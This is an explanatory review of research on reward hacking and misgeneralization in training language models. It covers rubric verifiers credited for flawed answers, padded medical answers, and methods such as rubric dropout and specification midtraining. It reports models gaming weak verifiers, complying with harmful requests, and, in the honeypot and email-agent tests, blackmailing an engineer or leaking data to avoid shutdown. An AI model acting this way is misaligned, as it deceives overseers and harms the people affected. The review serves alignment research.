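Developers can try to remove a known bias directly. Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's activations for long and short correct answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed it. This reduced the length bias with little loss of accuracy on other tests, and a similar correction reduced the bias against uncertainty. The method didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

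Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a recent reward model's scores, with a penalty for long answers. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the trained model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training on the same reward model without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

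Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. Developers therefore have to optimize a policy against the corrected reward model and check what else changes. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, but a policy could still exploit a feature that developers don't track.

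## How decomposed specifications misgeneralize

When an expert names the features that matter, the learner has less to guess. But the policy still learns to score well on the measures of those features, and it may exploit one of them at the expense of the goal. The verifier may also misjudge a feature, or the expert may have left one out.

### A bonus worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot must pass through a doorway to reach a goal five steps beyond it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. To help the robot find the way, the designers give it a bonus of 1 each time it enters the doorway. The discount factor is 0.95, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%.

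A robot that enters the doorway now and continues to the goal collects

1 + 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 8.7

A robot that keeps stepping out and back in, entering the doorway every second step, collects

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

The best policy for this reward never reaches the goal. Raising the goal's value to 12 would be just enough to fix this, but only for this discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, so the goal would have to be worth about 52.

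In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen 2016, a lecture on reward shaping).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to give this kind of guidance safely, with the potential shaping that Okudo and Yamada later used for their subgoals. The designers give each state s a potential, Φ(s), and add

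F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the doorway has a potential of 1 and every other state has 0, entering earns 0.95. Leaving on the next step earns −1, which is worth −0.95 after discounting. Each loop therefore adds up to zero, while going through the doorway to the goal earns 10 × 0.95⁵, or about 7.7.

The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over a whole attempt, the additions sum to

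Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (This assumes that the final state has a potential of 0, or that the attempt goes on forever with discounting.) Every policy that starts in the same state loses the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designers know more about the environment.

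Potential-based shaping can't correct a wrong reward or add a missing requirement, because it preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial estimates of future reward. The expert's advice is therefore only a first guess that experience can override. Suppose the pharmacist rates only the final advice but also wants the model to ask what else the patient takes. A shaping bonus might help the model discover that asking leads to better advice, but it wouldn't stop the model from skipping the question when it could get the same rating without asking.

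Even when shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, training may not find the best one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new environments. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong goal even though its reward was right. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

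Rubrics score each complete answer once, so a model can't collect points for the same criterion repeatedly. But it can still meet each criterion in the easiest way, such as by ending every answer with "ask your doctor". This is even easier when the verifier accepts less than the criterion requires.

### When the verifier is wrong

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria met.

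They trained one version with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

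Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier used in training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
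| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

According to the panel, most of the policy's apparent new progress was false by the end of training with the weak verifier. The verifier had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria at the start, but training reinforces any answer that receives credit, deserved or not. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

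Results with the weak and strong verifiers also diverged on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and was still 31.6% at step 450.

The panel could be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its unanimous verdicts and the strong verifier both scored about 0.80 on macro-F1, the measure of agreement described earlier. The strong verifier may therefore have been right about some of the credits the panel rejected. The weak verifier scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

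Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. For example, a verifier might credit an answer that only names paracetamol when the pharmacist's criterion is "names paracetamol, with the caution about dose and duration". In 35%, the verifier treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but different. It might, for instance, credit "may upset your stomach" as a warning about bleeding. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

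The researchers also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely the policy was to write those same answers without the rubric. If training is working, this likelihood should rise toward the likelihood with the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. It was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak verifier's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

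Those measurements also showed that the policy had learned little of the rubric. The panel gave even the untrained model 75% of the available points when it received the medical criteria as instructions, and 25% when it didn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the criteria above about 38%. In practice, nobody can supply a list of criteria for a question a patient has just asked.

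### When the rubric leaves something out

A verifier that applies every criterion correctly can still give high scores to bad answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medicine with the strong verifier. When they judged with the rubric, they preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%.

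The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows the change when the same trained model answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
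| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

These judges were not entirely neutral, because they had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Patients or physicians might have given completeness more weight. But a pharmacist would probably want those instructions too, and the rubric barely covered errors or padding.

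Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of the "contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the "be correct or avoid" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

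To see why a rubric like this produces long answers, suppose the model could add a sentence that has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 2 points and a 5% chance of being false. Adding it raises the expected score by 0.2 points. If no criterion mentions false statements, an error doesn't lower the score, and the model should keep adding sentences like this one. Adding the sentence would lower the expected score only if an error lost the answer more than 4 points. A criterion such as "contains no false statements", worth 5 points, would be enough to discourage the first error, but an answer that had already lost those points could add more errors without losing any more.

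The data fit this explanation. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of false claims didn't rise with the number of criteria met, so the answers may have contained more errors simply because they said more. These are correlations from one training run per setting, and the researchers didn't test the effect of changing the mix of criteria.

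The answers improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, meeting 60% of them, up from 26%, yet judges rated their safety slightly lower. An answer that tells a patient on warfarin to consult a doctor meets such a criterion even if the rest of the advice is dangerous.

### Who wrote these rubrics

The training rubrics came from RubricHub (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection written by language models. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted criteria from an example answer to each question. A model merged the drafts, then compared two strong answers and added criteria for whatever made an answer exceptional. The medical rubrics averaged over 30 criteria, compared with HealthBench's median of 11.

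Li and colleagues deliberately left out penalties for errors. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with penalties, it scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them. They attributed the lower score to the verifier, which often misjudged whether an answer contained the error being penalized. Adding the missing criteria may therefore help little until verifiers can apply them reliably.

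They had also told the models that each criterion should test only one thing. Even so, about a third of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found came from criteria with two or more requirements, where the verifier ignored at least one.

Rubrics written by experts might not fail as badly. HealthBench's physicians also wrote mostly about what an answer should contain, but criteria about correctness or things to avoid made up 22.5% of the weight, compared with 8.6% in RubricHub. Excluding ties, judgments with and without the rubric agreed on 59% of HealthBench prompts and 28% of RubricHub prompts. Experts may also be better at predicting which errors a model will make, as Gunjal and colleagues suspected.

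However, the study trained its policy only on RubricHub's rubrics and used the physicians' criteria only to test it. A policy trained on the physicians' criteria could learn to exploit any gaps in those criteria. The study also didn't train a policy on pairwise preferences, so it doesn't show whether rubrics are easier or harder to exploit than a reward model learned from comparisons.

### Dropping criteria at random

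A policy can rely on a shortcut if the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by leaving a new random selection of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. It scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub, again with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on questions outside the training set. The table shows the judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard and the science questions from ResearchQA.

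| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 22 points with none dropped. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But finding that point takes either a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues proposed or regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the verifier in this study.

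Without dropout, the late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the maximum length. Dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse in medicine than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what mattered. The researchers ran each condition only once.

The researchers' intuition, which they don't treat as established, is that dropout works by making narrow advantages less reliable. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from answers that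 do well on only one criterion.

Dropping criteria at random has less effect when they overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping half at random removes all three only about one time in eight. Overlap is common in some automatic rubrics. *RubricRAG* found that looking up related material improved a model's coverage of what experts would ask for, but could produce more redundant criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

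Dropout makes a rubric's criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing criterion. If no criterion covers false statements about vitamin K, no subset of the criteria will penalize them.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing rubric criteria before training starts. One of their examples is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

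Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious flaw. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model checks that the flaw is real and serious.
2. A repairing model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

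The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers where the better answer was already known. Rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, accuracy was 71.7%. The average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

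They also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. The most capable policy's rate rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%. These adjusted results suggest that the policies weren't winning just by writing more, but the study, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues' study, didn't track false claims during training.

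Language models carry out every step, so RubricArmor can fix only the flaws that a model recognizes. It might catch a false claim about vitamin K, which is easy to look up, but miss reasonable-sounding advice that a pharmacist knows patients will misread. A pharmacist, rather than a model, could review the flawed answers, though the researchers didn't test that. A later section covers ways to find missing criteria from people's preferences.

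### A robot without the right skill

A concept network may be missing a whole skill. As Gudimella and colleagues acknowledged, the robot then can't finish the task, however well it performs the skills it has.

In the experiment, the block started within 10 cm of a standard position. Suppose it slips out of the gripper on the way to the cube and lands 30 cm away. The skill for orienting the hand was never trained there. If its validity region covers only the positions it trained on, the skill does nothing when the selector chooses it, and the robot stands still until time runs out. If the designers made the region larger, the skill runs where nobody has tested it. The 500 successful test episodes apparently varied the starting positions in the same way as training, so they provide little evidence about accidents like this one.

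A decomposed specification can also fail between skills, because each skill has to end in a state from which the next one can start. If lifting sometimes leaves the block tilted too far for the stacking skill, both skills can pass their own tests while the robot still fails to stack the block.

A robot that stops is easy to notice, and a record of the skills it tried can help the designers work out what is missing. A missing criterion in a rubric can go unnoticed, because the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. If the pharmacist's model referred questions outside its validity regions to a person, it would likewise cause a delay in some cases instead of giving a wrong answer.

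Gudimella and colleagues said they had also built a selector that could learn new behavior to fill gaps, and promised details in a later publication. Such a selector might let the robot recover the dropped block. But no expert would have specified how, and the new behavior could misgeneralize like any other learned policy.

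## Demonstrations, written specifications and stated reasons

Reward models and rubrics produce scores that a policy can exploit. Demonstrations avoid this problem, but the model may copy the wrong features of an answer. Several studies from 2026 tried to prevent this by adding written reasons, either in the demonstrations or in documents given to the model first.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on written instructions paired with good answers. Before this stage, the model has only learned to continue text, so it might follow a patient's question with more questions of the same kind. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer. According to Ouyang and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found that training on a range of tasks with instructions also improved performance on tasks left out of training.

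The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes

L = −Σ log π(y* | x)

where y* is the demonstrated answer to prompt x. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the loss adds up how improbable the model found each token of the demonstration. Suppose the pharmacist's answer contains the words "please" and "paracetamol", and the model gave each a probability of 0.5. Each word adds 0.69 to the loss, although only one of them affects the patient's safety.

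The choice of demonstrations matters. Two public collections, FLAN and T0, add written instructions to existing language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of them. On requests from OpenAI's customers, both models did slightly worse than a model trained on demonstrations by the team's own contractors. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, and only 3.5% of their requests were for classification, a common task in public datasets.

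To make InstructGPT, the researchers then added reinforcement learning from the contractors' rankings. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the demonstration-only model 73.4% of the time. Against the same model, FLAN's answers were preferred 29.8% of the time and T0's 26.8%. InstructGPT's lead over the demonstration-only model is better evidence for the value of rankings than its lead over GPT-3, which was trained on neither demonstrations nor rankings. But InstructGPT was trained on the rankings in addition to the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much the contractors could have improved the model by spending the same extra time on more demonstrations.

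InstructGPT could also follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do such tasks with careful prompting, but didn't usually follow the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT had generalized the notion of following instructions. They didn't determine how much of this came from the demonstrations and how much from the comparisons.

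### Whether imitation generalizes as well as reinforcement learning

Early evidence favored preferences. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, examined each stage of training with human feedback. Reinforcement learning from preferences generalized better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. Reinforcement learning also made the models' outputs much less varied.

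Most of the later debate concerns a different kind of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. Studies in this debate compare training a model to copy someone else's answers with training it on its own attempts, and provide little evidence about preferences. In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up their experiments with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

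Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on correct moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right", then changed the instructions so that, for example, 1 meant up and 2 meant down. The models failed completely. The researchers then gave a model the new instructions but had the program accept only the old words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

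They tried two remedies. One gave the moves different random names in every training example. The other demonstrated the reasoning behind each move as well as the move itself. The table shows the results for a Qwen model, and its middle column averages three ways of renaming the moves.

| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
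| Correct moves, varied names | 91% | 88% | 9% |
| Moves with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| Moves with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 10% |

The model learned to read the instructions when the names varied, and written reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. Imitation with both did better than reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test. Results were similar in a card game that required arithmetic, except that reinforcement learning did better with a Llama model when there was an extra card.

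However, the demonstrated reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the supervised models were imitating solutions that reinforcement learning had found. A pharmacist's written reasoning might provide the same benefit, but the experiment didn't involve human reasoning.

The success of varied names is another reason for the pharmacist to include gels as well as tablets in the demonstrations.

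Lu and Feng (2026) also traced the difference to the data in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, which studied models that process both images and text. They argue that reinforcement learning automatically concentrates on examples of medium difficulty. This is consistent with GRPO, which learns nothing from a question when every answer earns the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning also copies the hard examples, which made performance on unfamiliar tasks significantly worse in their experiments. When they selected the supervised examples by difficulty, the models generalized better than those trained with reinforcement learning.

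Too little training can also make imitation look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at science and programming, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its accuracy on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its programming and instruction following had also improved.

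Repeating a smaller set of examples also worked better than adding new ones. With the same number of training updates and examples per update, 2,500 solutions seen eight times raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 59.9%, while 20,000 solutions seen once raised it to 46.8%. If this carries over to other subjects, an expert could write fewer demonstrations and have the model trained on them repeatedly. But the solutions came from a language model that wrote out long reasoning, and a pharmacist's answers would probably be much shorter.

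The habits in the reasoning, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, seem to be what transferred. Worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%. Mathematics answers with the long reasoning removed raised it only to 48.3%, and a set of low-quality solutions lowered it to 38.4%. Weaker models tended to imitate the length of the reasoning without gaining much from it.

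After training, the same habits made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, using phrases such as "for educational purposes" as justification. The effect was much smaller when the training answers left out the long reasoning. Training on written reasoning can therefore generalize in ways the teacher doesn't want, particularly if the reasoning shows how to reach an answer but never when to refuse.

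These results don't settle the matter in favor of imitation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model internally. Supervised fine-tuning quickly created specialized features (patterns of internal activity) that then stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes and kept more of what the original model had learned. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-trained model worse, and amplifying the same features in the original model improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

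Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, derived an upper bound on the generalization error of learning from preferences. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. They assumed a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features. As in the earlier proofs, the guarantee doesn't cover a feature that never varies in the data.

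### The same demonstrations with different specifications

Someone can add the right variation only if they know what to vary. Developers can instead tell the model what the demonstrations are meant to teach. Some already write a model specification, also called a constitution, which describes how their model should behave and often why. They commonly fine-tune the model on conversations in which it behaves as the document describes, but those conversations may fit other intentions equally well.

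In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on a large and varied collection of machine-written documents about the specification. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations as usual. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship program.

In the researchers' example, the demonstrations were chat transcripts in which the model expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability or because they value American products. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then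 fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

The copies generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on both the documents and the cheese preferences showed the intended values more strongly than models trained only on the documents.

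No number of cheese statements could distinguish between the two values, just as comparisons can't separate two features that always appear together. The documents made one explanation more plausible before the model received any demonstrations. Similarly, the pharmacist's answers about ibuprofen might fit both "avoid drugs that increase bleeding" and "avoid tablets", and a document explaining the danger of bleeding could make the first more plausible.

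The model learned to imitate the cheese transcripts, so they were not pairwise preferences, even though they expressed a liking for one cheese over another. A specification might also help a reward model interpret ambiguous comparisons, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Tests with an email agent

Li and colleagues then tested whether the method could prevent serious misbehavior. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by causing harm, for instance by leaking confidential information. The demonstrations contained only single exchanges with a user, so these long tasks with software tools were out of distribution.

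The specification discussed self-preservation and explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI system with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The researchers compared their method with fine-tuning on demonstrations that included written reasoning. This baseline follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method.

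| Rate of misaligned behavior | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning still beat demonstrations with reasoning but no documents. The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 when the demonstrations had no reasoning and about 10 when they did.

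Those factors leave out the documents, which contained 41 million tokens, and they measure training data rather than expert effort. The documents are machine-written, so a person's main contribution could be the specification, which takes the same time to write however many demonstrations follow. For Qwen3-32B, the advantage disappeared with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, because both methods reduced misaligned behavior almost to zero. The researchers said harder tests would be needed to distinguish the two methods.

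The tests were also more familiar in content than in form, since they put the model under pressure to protect itself, which the specification had discussed at length. A closer equivalent for the pharmacist would be a document explaining the danger of bleeding, followed by a question about a medicine it never mentioned.

In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader worried that a model that already has a sense of its identity might learn to comply outwardly with a specification instead of adopting it. One of the researchers replied that the models in the agentic tests had already been through instruction tuning because the team wanted to know whether the method worked on finished models. The cheese experiment used the intended order, with the documents before instruction tuning.

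### Rules, more rules or reasons

A developer who wants to improve a list of rules can make the rules more detailed or explain why they exist. Explanations might help a model work out what to do in situations that no rule covers. But a longer list of explicit rules also covers more situations, and general values may be too vague to prevent bad behavior.

Li and colleagues see this as part of the difference between OpenAI's specification and Anthropic's constitution, which relies more on judgment. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with both background values and explicit rules.

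To compare the two approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules. Another added the reasons and values behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the version with reasons. They trained Qwen models on documents and demonstrations based on each specification, using the same amount of data for each.

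If the pharmacist's rule is "recommend no other NSAID", the subrules might list naproxen, aspirin and others by name, and the reason might be "because bleeding is the main danger for a patient on warfarin". The subrules leave less doubt about the drugs they list, but the reason, like the descriptions discussed earlier, could also help an AI system decide about thrush gel, which is not an NSAID.

Both additions reduced misaligned behavior. They differed most clearly in their effect on what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

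| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Stating reasons probably makes it harder for a model to twist a rule's wording, because the model has also learned the rule's purpose. The version with subrules and the version with reasons were equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference between them.

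Dividing rules into subrules is a form of task decomposition, so this experiment comes close to comparing decomposition with explanation. But the rules concerned the general conduct of an AI system rather than a specialist subject, and the subrules were not subgoals to reach in order. An expert's subrules might contain knowledge that the model lacks, such as which medicines affect warfarin, and no general reason could replace that knowledge.

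### Showing the reasons in the demonstrations

In the same month, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic had dealt with similar misbehavior in its own models. In tests, models in the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed gaps in the safety training. Most of it had been reinforcement learning from human feedback on ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using software tools. This training had been enough for models that only chatted. The failure shows that preference training can fail in kinds of situations it leaves out, but demonstrations with the same gap might have failed too.

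The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, in this case through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned it on them. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

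Selecting the transcripts with a preference model, the reward model Anthropic used for training on human feedback, did even worse. The researchers suspected that this model's scores were a poor guide to how to behave in such situations. They used it only to choose demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how well training on new comparisons of honeypot behavior would have worked.

The researchers then changed how the model wrote its responses by giving it extra instructions while generating the transcripts, for example to think carefully about its role and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses reached the same decisions as the old ones but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens reduced it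 to about 1%. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the gain from better responses didn't come from having more of them.

The reasons in these transcripts appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. Including them there resembles the pharmacist writing "avoid ibuprofen, because it makes bleeding more likely" instead of just "avoid ibuprofen".

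### Learning from advice to other people

A model trained on honeypots might only learn to recognize honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues therefore created a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, the user might be able to achieve a reasonable goal by getting around the people meant to oversee them. The model never has to act, use tools or consider its own survival.

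Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the honeypots as training on the 85-million-token dataset. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment, which neither dataset resembled. Training on correct behavior in honeypots improved the honeypot score but didn't reduce misalignment on held-out assessments. Such training can do harm if a developer relies on the honeypots to detect problems, because the score improves while the underlying fault remains.

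The quality of the advice was essential. Claude wrote each response with part of Anthropic's constitution in mind, then reviewed it against that part and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% with it. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions made little difference.

Rewriting may have improved the responses in ways other than giving better reasons, so the experiment isolates the effect of reasons less cleanly than the comparison of specifications does. Still, both studies found that the model generalized better from examples of correct behavior when it also learned why the behavior was correct.

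Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. In the best version, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement persisted after further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models learned facts about the constitution more reliably from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. But even later models' answers about what Claude believes didn't fully match their answers about what they themselves believe.

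When the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat training, without changing the users' requests, honeypot scores improved faster during reinforcement learning. This resembles Lin and colleagues' result with renamed moves, since both changes varied parts of the prompt that had previously been fixed.

### Results from other companies

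The main evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, which trained the models in the second study and helped design most of the tests. Work at two other companies gives partial support.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported mostly negative results with a different kind of document. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

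On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. On realistic tasks with tools, their average scores didn't differ significantly. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy given documents about bad behavior did better than the one given documents about good behavior.

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found that documents alone had far less effect than documents followed by demonstrations. It's harder to reconcile with the lasting benefit that Kutasov and colleagues found from stories and documents. The difference may be because their later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Their documents also described one particular character in detail, whereas OpenAI's contained separate fictional scenarios.

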